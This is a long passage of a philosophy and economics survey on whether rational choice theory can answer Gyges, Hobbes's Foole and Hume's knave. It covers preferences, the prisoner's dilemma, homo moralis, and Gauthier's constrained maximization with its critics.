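Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, removes Becker's ambiguity by defining preference without mentioning welfare. A preference, as economists use the idea, ranks alternatives by everything the person considers relevant to the choice. The ranking is subjective because it depends on how she understands the alternatives, and total because it includes everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

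In everyday speech, someone might say she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to go out. In Hausman's sense, if she goes because the promise matters more to her, she prefers to go. He departs from ordinary usage because economists predict choices from preferences, beliefs and constraints. If a sense of duty could change a person's choice without changing her preference, their predictions would go wrong.

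Sen said that economists use "preferred" to mean either "better for the person" or "chosen". Hausman thinks neither meaning matches what economists do. Against the first, he gives the example of Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain the Senate although she is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her interests. The second meaning fails in cases like Romeo's, where the choice rests on a false belief.

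In the example of Nora and her sick uncle, only C, the ranking she acts on, is a preference ranking in Hausman's sense. Her rankings by welfare, with and without sympathy, are partial evaluations that may influence it. Hausman can agree with Sen that people make all these evaluations, and much of their disagreement is about which evaluations to call preferences. Hausman reserves the word for the ranking that combines with beliefs to produce a choice. He grants that this concept is poorly suited to studying how people deliberate, which is what Sen wanted rankings of rankings for. Philip Pettit uses a similarly broad idea of goals to defend self-goal choice, the assumption that only a person's own goals guide her choices.

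### Whether a cooperator was ever in the dilemma

Binmore applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore separates modeling a game from analyzing it. The theorist first writes down payoffs that reflect everything that motivates the players, including sympathy and commitment, and then works out what the players will do.

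Suppose that Tanya would hate to betray a partner who stayed silent, and that this lowers her utility for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. She gets 3 if both cooperate, so defecting no longer dominates, and she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Binmore, critics who say that a decent person would cooperate in the dilemma have changed the game while analyzing it.

Binmore also bases this argument on revealed preference. We ask what Tanya would do if she knew that Cinque would cooperate, and if she would defect, we assign that outcome the higher payoff. We do the same for the case where she knows that Cinque would defect. On this account it is nonsense to say that she defects because the payoff is higher, since we assigned the higher payoff only because she would defect.

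Lehtinen accepts the separation of modeling from analysis but rejects this basis for it. In the actual game Tanya does not know what Cinque will do, so a choice she would make with that knowledge is a choice in a different situation. And if theorists may use choices she never faces, they could also ask her to choose between both players staying silent and both confessing, and she would choose for both to stay silent. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, points out that the table also represents Tanya as preferring the outcomes in which Cinque cooperates. Her behavior cannot reveal this preference, because she does not choose Cinque's action.

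These objections are reasons not to define payoffs by choices, but they do not show that a rational player would cooperate once the payoffs include everything she cares about. They also do not establish how often people face a true prisoner's dilemma. A table of prison terms or sums of money does not give the players' utilities, and a theorist has to find out what the players care about before she can assign them.

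### Inequality aversion and *homo moralis*

Economists have proposed several formulas that turn material payoffs, such as money, into utilities that include a concern for others. In the examples that follow, the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table are amounts of money.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suggested in 1999 that many people dislike inequality. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, her utility in their model is

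U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much Tanya minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. If Cinque cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so she does at least as well by cooperating when β is 2/5 or more. If Cinque defects, she gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects however much she dislikes inequality. When β is above 2/5, Tanya therefore wants to do whatever Cinque does, much like the shopkeepers in Sen's assurance game.

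Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different model agent in 2013. In Alger and Weibull, in *Homo moralis*, this agent weighs her own payoff against the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does. Write π(x,y) for the material payoff to someone who does x when the other player does y. The agent's utility is

U = (1 − κ)π(x,y) + κπ(x,x).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. With κ at 0 she is *homo oeconomicus* and cares only about her own payoff. With κ at 1 she is *homo kantiensis*, named after Immanuel Kant, and does what would be best if everyone did likewise. For the standard payoffs, and leaving aside strategies that randomize, her utilities are:

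| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ |
| She defects | 5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ | 1(1 − κ) + 1κ = 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is best when 3 is at least 5 − 4κ, or κ is at least 1/2. Against a defector, it is best when 3κ is at least 1, or κ is at least 1/3. She is indifferent at exactly these thresholds. They differ because she gives up 2 points by cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the imagined gain from everyone cooperating is 2 points in both cases.

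This has an odd consequence for an agent with an intermediate κ. At κ = 0.4, she gets 3.4 from exploiting a cooperator and only 3 from cooperating, so she exploits him. Against a defector, she gets 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. An inequality-averse player would never do this. "Concern for others" can thus lead to opposite behavior in the same game, depending on how the economist models it.

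*Homo moralis* evaluates her own conduct by what would happen if others copied her, but she does not expect them to. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that κ represents a preference and not a belief. She therefore does not make the mistake that Binmore has often criticized. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother used to ask him, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He would silently object that he was not everybody, and he thinks that Kant and Spinoza reasoned no better than she did. He is right about cause and effect, since Tanya's silence does not make Cinque silent. But because Binmore is neutral about ends, he has no ground for calling *Homo moralis*'s preference irrational. John Roemer models a related idea with what he calls a Kantian equilibrium.

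### Why evolution can favor *homo moralis*

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive if people with higher material payoffs left more descendants or imitators and nobody could see anyone else's preferences. The answer depends on who meets whom. Suppose nearly everyone in a population does x and a few newcomers do y. If people meet at random, the newcomers almost always meet someone who does x. But people often deal with relatives, neighbors or members of their own group, so newcomers may meet one another more often than they would by chance.

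Let σ be the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer. Alger and Weibull call this the index of assortativity. A newcomer's average payoff is

(1 − σ)π(y,x) + σπ(y,y).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with σ in place of κ. If the existing population is *homo moralis* with κ equal to σ, and x is their best reply to one another, then x already maximizes this expression, so no newcomers can do better by acting differently. Alger and Weibull therefore find that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity.

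The standard payoffs give the same thresholds as before. A few defectors in a population of cooperators average 5 − 4σ, while the cooperators average 3, so the defectors die out if σ is above 1/2. A few cooperators among defectors average 3σ, while the defectors average 1, so the cooperators spread if σ is above 1/3. If each child copied one parent at random and dealt only with siblings, σ would be 1/2.

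When people meet at random, σ is 0 and the result favors *homo oeconomicus*. When people tend to meet others like themselves, the result explains how a taste for universal rules could persist among people who do not set out to benefit from having it. But it gives someone who lacks this taste no reason to acquire it, because what spreads in a population may not be good for a particular person or morally right. It also doesn't establish how large κ is in real people, which experimenters have tried to estimate from choices in games.

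### Taxes and trade with moral agents

Economists can use the formula to make predictions, and Fosgerau and Weibull apply it to taxes on goods that harm the environment. Suppose that each unit of a good does €10 of damage, spread over a large population, and that every consumer knows this and has a κ of 0.3. A consumer who does not know what happens to the tax revenue buys the good only if its value to her exceeds its price by more than €3. Since she already takes account of €3 of the damage, the best tax is €7.

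If she knows that the government returns the revenue to consumers, the best tax is instead the full €10. When she imagines others buying as she does, she counts both the damage from their purchases and the tax money that would come back to her. With a tax of €10 these cancel out, and she behaves like *homo oeconomicus*. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys from Canada and Switzerland in which many residents did not know about the carbon-tax rebates they received, so real populations probably contain both kinds of consumer.

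Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studies two people who each choose an asking price and a highest bid before they learn who will be the seller. Suppose the item costs the seller 4 to provide and is worth 10 to the buyer. If both people ask for 12 and bid at most 2, they will never trade, and neither can gain by changing only her own price and bid. But suppose either of them gives even a small weight, κ, to how she would do if the other person acted as she does. If she moves her price and bid to 7, she loses nothing against her actual partner, and she would gain from trading with someone who made the same choice. The no-trade outcome is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

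A small κ also removes all the losses from hidden information in Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, as long as every possible trade is worth making. If some items are worth less to the buyer than they cost the seller, and only the seller can tell which, κ has to be fairly high. Altruists, who care directly about the other person's payoff, generally need to care a good deal to achieve the same result.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of the language model GPT-4o on choices computed from the utility function of the self-interested *homo oeconomicus*, and another on choices computed from that of *homo moralis*. In a simulated market with two sellers, the *homo moralis* version set lower prices than the self-interested version, whether the instructions encouraged collusion or competition.

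### Whether the theory still says anything

If any motive can be a preference, an economist can "explain" Dudgeon's walk to the gallows by saying that he preferred to hang. Hausman complains that, under revealed preference theory, the answer to why David chose x would always be that David preferred x. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that an explanation can work by unifying many separate choices under one pattern. This helps when the pattern covers more than the choice we wanted to explain, so it doesn't help with Dudgeon if his one choice is all we have.

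Consistency rules out less than it seems to, because a theorist can redescribe the options. Someone may prefer bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there is none. An economist can reasonably make these preferences consistent by treating bread with butter and bread without butter as different options. But the same method could make a person who pays to trade x for y, y for z and z for x count as consistent, if we treat "x when the alternative is y" as a different option from "x when the alternative is z". Without some limit on redescription, no set of choices would be inconsistent. Whether moral choices fit a fixed ranking therefore depends partly on which descriptions we allow.

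Binmore does not mind if these devices make the theory a tautology, since he wants a framework that nobody disputes. He is much stricter about claims that people really have some particular utility function. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) treats fitting a function to observed behavior as an empty exercise unless the function predicts behavior in new situations. He thinks inequality aversion fails this test.

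Binmore mainly criticizes the evidence that Fehr and Schmidt drew from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They said they had used results from this game to set α and β, then predicted behavior in other games. Citing the economist Avner Shaked, Binmore objects that the results only narrowed α and β to a range, so they needed further information to pick values within it. He adds that in his own experiments with a two-stage version of the game, no utility function based only on the players' money could fit the data.

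Capraro, Halpern and Perc review other failures of this kind in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (2022). In an experiment by Uri Gneezy, people chose differently between the same two divisions of money when taking the more profitable one required a lie. A utility function that depends only on the amounts must treat the two situations alike, so it cannot describe these people's preferences. An economist can add a dislike of lying, but then has to test the new function too.

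The objection that the theory is empty therefore applies to the bare theory but not to theories that specify what people care about. Fosgerau and Weibull's model, for example, differs from one in which people feel good about not buying harmful goods. If a government caps total emissions, that good feeling remains, but a *homo moralis* consumer who knows about the cap realizes that more buying would only raise the price of emission permits. When the cap is tight enough, there is an equilibrium in which she stops limiting her purchases. Researchers could test which of these happens. An economist who makes such predictions, however, must commit to a particular utility function, which may be wrong, and so can no longer rely on the reply that moral concerns can always be written in somehow.

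### The dispute over what preferences are

In a 2024 article in *Economics and Philosophy*, Hausman answers three critics who think he has misdescribed preferences. Erik Angner objected that forming a complete ranking by everything relevant would take an enormous amount of thought, and that economists do not assume people do this. Hausman replies that such a ranking need not be careful. It can rest on whim or ignorance, as long as everything that influences the choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking. He agrees that no one has complete and transitive preferences about everything, but treats them as an idealization that works well enough when the options are few.

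*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) raises a more fundamental challenge. Johanna Thoma argues that economists can allow for a person's beliefs when they describe her options and still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices. She also argues that the preferences in the theory are too detailed to be mental states. We ordinarily think of ourselves as preferring, say, coffee to tea, but a person with that preference may still drink tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To make her preferences independent of context, the theorist has to treat them as rankings of whole situations, and people don't have attitudes toward anything so detailed.

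Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. Somebody who has watched Thoma choose drinks for weeks may still be surprised when she has tea because of a sore throat. Economists also cannot avoid referring to the mind by talking about what a person would choose. If they say that someone would choose toast if she believed that toast and bran flakes were both available, they ascribe to her a disposition that depends on a belief, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference. He concedes a point to Francesco Guala, who thinks that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, and now limits his mental account to human beings.

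In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma accepts that idealizations are often harmless, but she sees no guarantee that the description that best captures a person's choices will also match what is in that person's mind. She would first find the pattern in the choices and then ask which mental states explain it. She expects the answer usually to involve partial evaluations of particular features.

Thoma's approach suits Sen's purposes better than it may appear. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, saying that Dudgeon prefers to hang leaves his motive open, and an investigator can still ask whether he acted from love, pride or commitment. On Hausman's account, the preference already reflects his moral reasons and everything else that matters to him.

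### Whether it still advises anyone

Rational choice theory does give advice about beliefs and means. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. Binmore calls this irrational because the fox lets what he can get affect what he believes. A landlord makes a similar mistake when, to avoid paying for heating repairs, he convinces himself that his tenants do not mind the cold. Some wrongdoing depends on such wishful thinking, and the theory can criticize that thinking without taking a moral position.

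The theory is less help to a person torn between duty and interest. Suppose Nora has not decided whether to visit her uncle or go to the cinema. According to the theory, she should choose whichever she ranks higher when she takes everything into account, but she doesn't have that ranking yet, and her difficulty is forming it. If her choice defines her preference, the advice is empty, because whatever she does will count as following it. On Hausman's definition she can at least make a mistake, for example by ranking her options in a circle, but the definition doesn't specify how much her uncle should count.

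### The consistent villain

Rational choice theory is neutral about ends, which answers the charge that it recommends bad behavior. The theory requires wrongdoing only of people whose preferences already favor it, and it does not require anyone to have such preferences. So Sen's fool is only one of the many kinds of people the theory can describe.

But the same neutrality means that Gyges also counts as rational, because his choices fit his preference ranking. An economist may call him wicked, but she cannot base this criticism on the theory.

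Becker's account of crime offers two ways to deter such a man, making conviction more likely or punishment more severe, but the ring makes both useless. Becker says he was once puzzled about why theft harms society, since it seems only to move wealth from one person to another. He concluded that the harm lay in the time and equipment thieves spend on stealing. This explanation identifies a real loss but leaves out the wrong done to the person they steal from.

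The theory also gives us no basis for advising Gyges to change his preferences. Binmore says it cannot model people who choose to change their most basic preferences by taking up new habits. Sen's shopkeepers would both gain if both acted as if they had other preferences, but Gyges would lose a kingdom by doing so. Binmore does not consider this a defect, since he thinks we should criticize a villain's ethics, not his rationality. Philosophers who believe the king's life gives Gyges a reason to spare him, whatever Gyges wants, will say Gyges has made a mistake in his practical reasoning. To show this, they need an account of reasons that does not start from his preferences.

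## The reply that keeping agreements serves self-interest

Another way to answer Gyges is to leave his preferences as they are and argue that wrongdoing serves them badly. Hobbes tries this in his reply to the Foole in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. The Foole grants that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that "injustice" is the right name for breaking them. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since he thinks each person has reason to pursue only his own good. In one of his examples, which is close to Gyges's crime, an heir kills the reigning king, who may even be his father, and takes the throne. Hobbes complains that through such reasoning "successful wickedness hath obtained the name of virtue".

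Hobbes thinks that if two people exchange promises and neither has any assurance that the other will perform, there is no valid covenant to break. The Foole's question therefore arises only when the other party has already performed, as when a buyer has received a horse but still owes the money, or when some power can make people perform.

Hobbes argues that we should judge the buyer's choice by what he could foresee, so a reckless breach does not become reasonable because it happens to benefit him. He adds that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. They will accept him only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly count on their mistakes. Hobbes similarly answers the heir that a rebel has no good grounds to expect success and, if he does succeed, teaches others how to overthrow him.

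This argument can work even if discovery is unlikely. Suppose the buyer would gain 10 by cheating and lose 1,000 if his allies abandoned him. He should then pay for the horse whenever the chance of losing them is above 1 percent. But exclusion does much less harm in a large city, where someone who loses one set of associates can find another. Hobbes also assumes that the covenant-breaker "declares" his attitude by his conduct, which isn't true of a man who cheats in secret. Nobody can be certain of secrecy, but the Foole can still argue that cheating is rational when the odds favor it.

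In the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a cheat who waits for such odds. Hume thinks that generosity, good manners and most other virtues plainly benefit the people who have them. He makes a possible exception for justice, which includes respect for property. Society could not exist without justice, but a "sensible knave" may notice that a particular dishonest act would add a good deal to his fortune and do society no serious harm. The knave therefore generally follows the rules and "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

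Hume admits it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one. He says honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh. They also have the satisfaction of seeing knaves who meant to cheat in moderation give in to temptation and lose their reputations for good. In Hume's view, even a knave who is never caught has traded the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

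The point about temptation gives a careful knave much less reason to stop looking for exceptions than it gives a knave with poor self-control. The appeal to conscience works only on people who have one. Hume concedes that a man who feels no reluctance to do wrong has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and that we should expect him to act accordingly. Hume also denies that reason sets our ends, so he cannot call such a man irrational for lacking the feeling.

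### What repeated dealings add

Game theorists can make part of Hobbes's answer exact by supposing the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. With the standard payoffs, Tanya gets 3 in a round where both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects and 1 if both defect. Suppose Cinque cooperates until Tanya defects, and always defects after that.

Let δ be the weight of each round compared with the round before it. It reflects both Tanya's patience and the chance that there will be another round. If that chance is 90 percent, and she values a payoff in the next round at 90 percent of the same payoff now, δ is 0.81. If she always cooperates, she can expect

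3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2, which means that the next round counts at least half as much as this one. With δ at 0.6, she gets 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by defecting. With δ at 0.4, she gets 5 by cooperating and about 5.7 by defecting.

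This calculation involves no sympathy, so it explains how two entirely selfish traders could deal honestly for years. But it depends on how Cinque behaves. She would do better to defect if he always defected or always forgave her for defecting.

The calculation also gives her no reason to cooperate with a stranger she will never meet again, because δ is then 0. Even a long series of rounds may not give two players a reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. Cooperating in that round cannot bring any later benefit, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

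Secrecy weakens the incentive in another way. Suppose Cinque discovers each of Tanya's defections only with probability d, and keeps cooperating until he discovers one. By defecting, she gains 2 points now and risks losing 2 points in every later round. Keeping the agreement serves her interest only if d is at least (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.9, she does better by defecting whenever the chance of discovery is below one in nine.

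A threat to stop cooperating also has little force when the stronger party can do without the weaker one. An employer who can replace a worker the same afternoon loses little when she refuses to come back. People who will live two centuries from now cannot withhold anything from people alive today.

### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier set out to answer the Foole even for one-time dealings. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defends what he regards as the traditional conception of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of individual interest. He accepts the economists' view that rational people maximize utility, and he doesn't restrict what they may want. He also assumes that they take no interest in one another's interests, because he wants to show that even people without sympathy have reason to be moral.

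Gauthier thinks self-interested people would need no moral constraints in a perfectly competitive market of the kind Edgeworth described. They need constraints in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where choosing separately leaves everyone worse off than cooperating would. He thinks morality consists of the constraints they would agree to in order to gain from cooperating.

Gauthier proposes a rule for setting the terms of an agreement, called minimax relative concession. Suppose Ann and Ben can dig a shared well. The arrangement best for Ann, while leaving Ben no worse off than before, gives her a gain of 60. The arrangement best for Ben gives him a gain of 30 and Ann nothing. If they compromise on 40 for Ann and 10 for Ben, Ann gives up one third of her largest possible gain and Ben gives up two thirds of his. If they settle on 30 and 15, each gives up half. Gauthier's rule is to make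 the largest proportional sacrifice as small as possible, so they should choose 30 and 15. The rule uses only proportions of each person's own gain, so Gauthier avoids the comparisons of utility between people that Harsanyi needed.

A bandit could improve his terms by stealing Ben's tools before the talks begin. Gauthier rules this out with a condition he calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. Roughly, nobody may improve her position by making another person worse off than he would have been without her. Gauthier defends the condition with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to keep serving them voluntarily. Once the masters have given up their whips, the former slaves have no reason to keep to terms they accepted only because of the whips.

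### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Even if the terms are fair, Ben may do better by staying at home once Ann has started digging. Gauthier therefore compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits her most, given what others do. A constrained maximizer is willing to play her part in a joint plan if two conditions hold. The plan must be beneficial and roughly fair to her if everyone follows it. She must also expect to gain more by playing her part, given what the others are likely to do, than she would if everyone acted separately.

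The second condition protects Tanya from being exploited. If t is the chance that Cinque cooperates, her expected payoff from cooperating is 3t, and each gets 1 if neither cooperates. As a constrained maximizer, she therefore cooperates only if t is above one third.

The constrained maximizer also differs from a straightforward maximizer who keeps her word for the sake of her reputation. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that both might reciprocate cooperation in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, but only the constrained maximizer would still cooperate in the last round, if she expected her partner to be one too.

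Gauthier asks which disposition a person would choose if she wanted to maximize her utility. He first assumes that people are transparent, meaning that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 3 each. A straightforward maximizer gets only 1, because nobody will cooperate with her. She may object that if a partner cooperated, she would get 5 where a constrained maximizer would get 3. Gauthier answers that she will not meet a partner who will cooperate with her. McClennen explains that a constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities her disposition brings her rather than from the choices she makes.

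This answer is less secure in larger groups. Jordan Howard Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes a three-person dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straightforward one. Row and Column get 3 each if they cooperate without Level, and 2 each if everybody defects, so they do better to cooperate even though they know that Level will defect and benefit from their restraint. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would stop cooperating, and Row's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Row therefore has a reason to remain constrained, but Level has no reason to become constrained. Many public goods work this way. For example, two families who build a flood wall may be unable to keep a third from benefiting.

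Sobel also objects to Gauthier's method of choosing a disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. A person cannot find her best disposition by comparing how well each would serve her in an unchanging population if other people's dispositions depend on hers.

### How well people must read one another

Gauthier accepts that real people are translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but may still get them wrong. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in a population, and p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the constrained maximizer fails to recognize the other's disposition and cooperates while the other defects. In every other case both people defect and each gets 1.

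With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximizer can expect

r[3p + (1 − p)] + (1 − r)[0q + (1 − q)] = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer can expect

r[5q + (1 − q)] + (1 − r) = 1 + 4rq.

Constraint therefore pays when 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives the condition

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximizers, r | Constraint pays if p/q is above |
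|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. Then p/q is 4, and constrained maximizers average 1.7, compared with 1.4 for straightforward maximizers. If q rises to 0.4, p/q falls to 2, and straightforward maximizers do better, averaging 1.8 compared with 1.6 for constrained maximizers.

Gauthier's own formula uses a scale on which being exploited has utility 0 and exploiting someone has utility 1. If u is the utility of mutual defection and v the utility of mutual cooperation, constraint pays when

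p/q > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u/[r(v − u)].

Dividing the standard payoffs by 5 puts them on this scale, with u at 0.2 and v at 0.6. The first fraction is then 0.8/0.4 = 2, and the second is 0.2(1 − r)/(0.4r) = (1 − r)/(2r), so the formulas agree. Gauthier's illustration sets u at 1/3 and v at 2/3, which raises the threshold to 3 when half the population is constrained.

The first fraction compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. If the payoff from exploitation were 21 instead of 5, the fraction would be 10 instead of 2, and people would have to be very good at recognizing one another for constraint to be in their interest. A person might do better still with a mixed disposition, keeping small agreements and breaking one when the gain is very large. Hume's knave has a similar disposition. Partners who could detect it would keep him out of high-stakes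 dealings, but they may not be able to detect it until he has already been in one.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation, which could happen when only one of two constrained maximizers recognizes the other. He argues that the reasoning is still flawed as an account of strategic choice, because it may apply only to one actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

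When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the formula implies that each person does better to be constrained if more than a fifth of the population already is. Below that share, each does better to be straightforward, and every person who gives up constraint makes it less attractive to the rest. A Foole in a society of Fooles therefore has no good reason to become honest, though a newcomer to an honest society may.

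### Whether a useful disposition makes an act rational

Suppose the condition holds and Tanya becomes a constrained maximizer. Cinque sees this and stays silent. Tanya could now get 5 by confessing, rather than 3 by staying silent. Gauthier thinks staying silent is still rational for her, because she is acting on a disposition that it was rational to adopt. This inference from the rationality of the disposition to the rationality of the act has drawn more criticism than any other part of his theory.

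Derek Parfit, who also attacked the self-interest theory itself, described what he called rational irrationality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants the robber to kill them. The robber can no longer get anything by threatening him. Parfit argued that it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is irrational. An act can therefore be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

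Gauthier could reply that a drugged man is not really choosing. Another of Parfit's cases avoids this reply. A person who lives at the mercy of a bully makes herself into someone who ignores all threats. The bully can see this, so he has no reason to threaten her. One day he forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless she does what he wants. She knows he will carry out the threat. It was rational for her to become a person who ignores threats, but it is hard to believe that ignoring this one is rational. Gauthier accepted some conclusions of this kind. In the 1980s he argued that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate against a nuclear attack, it would be rational to retaliate when the attack came.

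Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle removes the threats and the violence. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will read your intention, and if you had it, you will have the money by morning and keep it whether or not you drink. You may not arrange an outside incentive, such as a bet that you will drink, or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

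By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day, so you will have no reason to drink. You can see this tonight, and it is hard to intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do. Kavka concluded that a rational person may be unable to form the intention, however much she would like to. Tanya has a similar problem if Cinque acts first. She wants him to believe that she will cooperate, but once he has acted, cooperating brings her no further benefit.

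MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constrained maximizer's disposition is. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. Gauthier defines a rational choice as one that maximizes the satisfaction of present preferences, so her cooperation would not be a rational choice. Her disposition could instead be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. Cooperating would then be rational and voluntary, but she would no longer be constrained, because she would be doing what she most wanted.

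The mechanism also has a timing problem. If a rational person adopts whichever disposition would serve her best, Tanya should become constrained before Cinque chooses and straightforward afterwards. Gauthier might answer that only a permanent disposition could persuade Cinque to cooperate. MacIntosh agrees that this gives Tanya a reason to want a permanent disposition, but he does not agree that it makes her later act rational. On this reading, he says, she has arranged for herself "to behave irrationally".

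MacIntosh prefers the second interpretation. Tanya starts out wanting only a short sentence. She realizes that she would get a shorter one if she came to prefer, above all, cooperating with people who have the same preference. Her original preferences make it rational to adopt this new one, which then makes it rational to stay silent. She doesn't risk being exploited, because the new preference concerns only people who share it. MacIntosh makes her cooperation depend on what Cinque prefers rather than on what he does, because otherwise each would wait for the other to decide first.

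This solution assumes that people can change what they want because the change would be useful. Sobel doubts that usefulness is the right test of whether a preference is rational. He imagines a person who is sure that only people who don't want wealth gain it. She would have a reason to stop wanting wealth, but her desire could still be rational, because she may go on wanting wealth however long she thinks about what it is and what it makes possible.

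In response to arguments like Gauthier's, Binmore doubts that rational people have the willpower to commit themselves in advance to a way of playing, and that others can read their faces well enough to know they have done so. If people could make visible commitments, he would say they were playing a different game, in which making the commitment is a move. He would also say that someone with MacIntosh's new preferences no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma.

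Defenders of Gauthier can answer that a theory on which straightforward maximization is rational fails by its own standard, since the people who follow it end up with less utility. But under that theory it can be rational for Tanya to acquire the disposition to cooperate and still be a mistake for her to cooperate later, just as it can be rational to take the drug in Parfit's robbery. Parfit's cases seem to refute the general principle that acting on a useful disposition is always rational. They leave open whether a narrower principle could cover keeping agreements.

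### Resolute choice and Gauthier's later view

Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* contains a case for testing such a principle. Two neighboring farmers have corn that will ripen on different days, and each needs help with the harvest. Suppose each loses 1 by helping and gains 3 from being helped. If both help, each has a net gain of 2. But once one farmer has helped, the other can keep the full 3 by not helping in return. The farmer who must help first expects this and refuses, so neither gains anything.

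McClennen argued that the second farmer can escape this result by being resolute. A resolute farmer decides that the exchange of help is worthwhile, and then does his part because he has decided on it. By contrast, a farmer who promises to help and later changes his mind gives his neighbor no reason to trust him, and a more sophisticated farmer, who foresees that he would change his mind, does not make the plan at all. Two farmers who each know the other is resolute gain 2 each, without needing anything external to make them keep the agreement.

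McClennen does not think such a farmer acts against his preferences. The farmer's plan affects how he ranks the acts that belong to it, so staying at home after accepting help is a different option for him from staying at home on an ordinary day. McClennen therefore suggests it may be misleading to call the farmer a constrained maximizer. He thinks preferences that vary with context can be useful and therefore rational, though he knows most theorists regard them as a fault. He also insists that each farmer pursues his own advantage, whereas some readers see in Gauthier a form of team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do.

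MacIntosh asks why anyone should keep such a resolution if he would still prefer the result of breaking it. Replying that resolute people do better repeats the inference that Parfit attacked. But the farmer is in a better position than the drugged father, because he can see the whole plan and understand how he benefits from it. The dispute is about when we should assess his choice. Judged from the day he made the agreement, helping is part of the best plan open to him, but judged from the next morning, he already has his harvest and would gain nothing from a day's work helping. The usual consistency conditions on preferences do not settle which standpoint is right.

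Gauthier narrowed his principle in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). Roughly, he now held that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The second farmer passes this test, since he gains 2 by helping and would have gained nothing without the agreement. Someone who has won Kavka's million should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But nobody should carry out a nuclear threat that has failed to deter, because doing so is worse than never having made the threat. The woman who ignores threats should give in to the forgetful bully, since dying is worse than the life she had before.

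The revised test deals with Parfit's hardest cases, but it leaves out the option that would be best for the farmer, which is to make the agreement, accept help and then stay at home. Gauthier can reply that the farmer never really had this option if his neighbor would have seen through him. But if the farmer could have fooled him, the argument for helping no longer applies, and the farmer is in the same position as the sensible knave.

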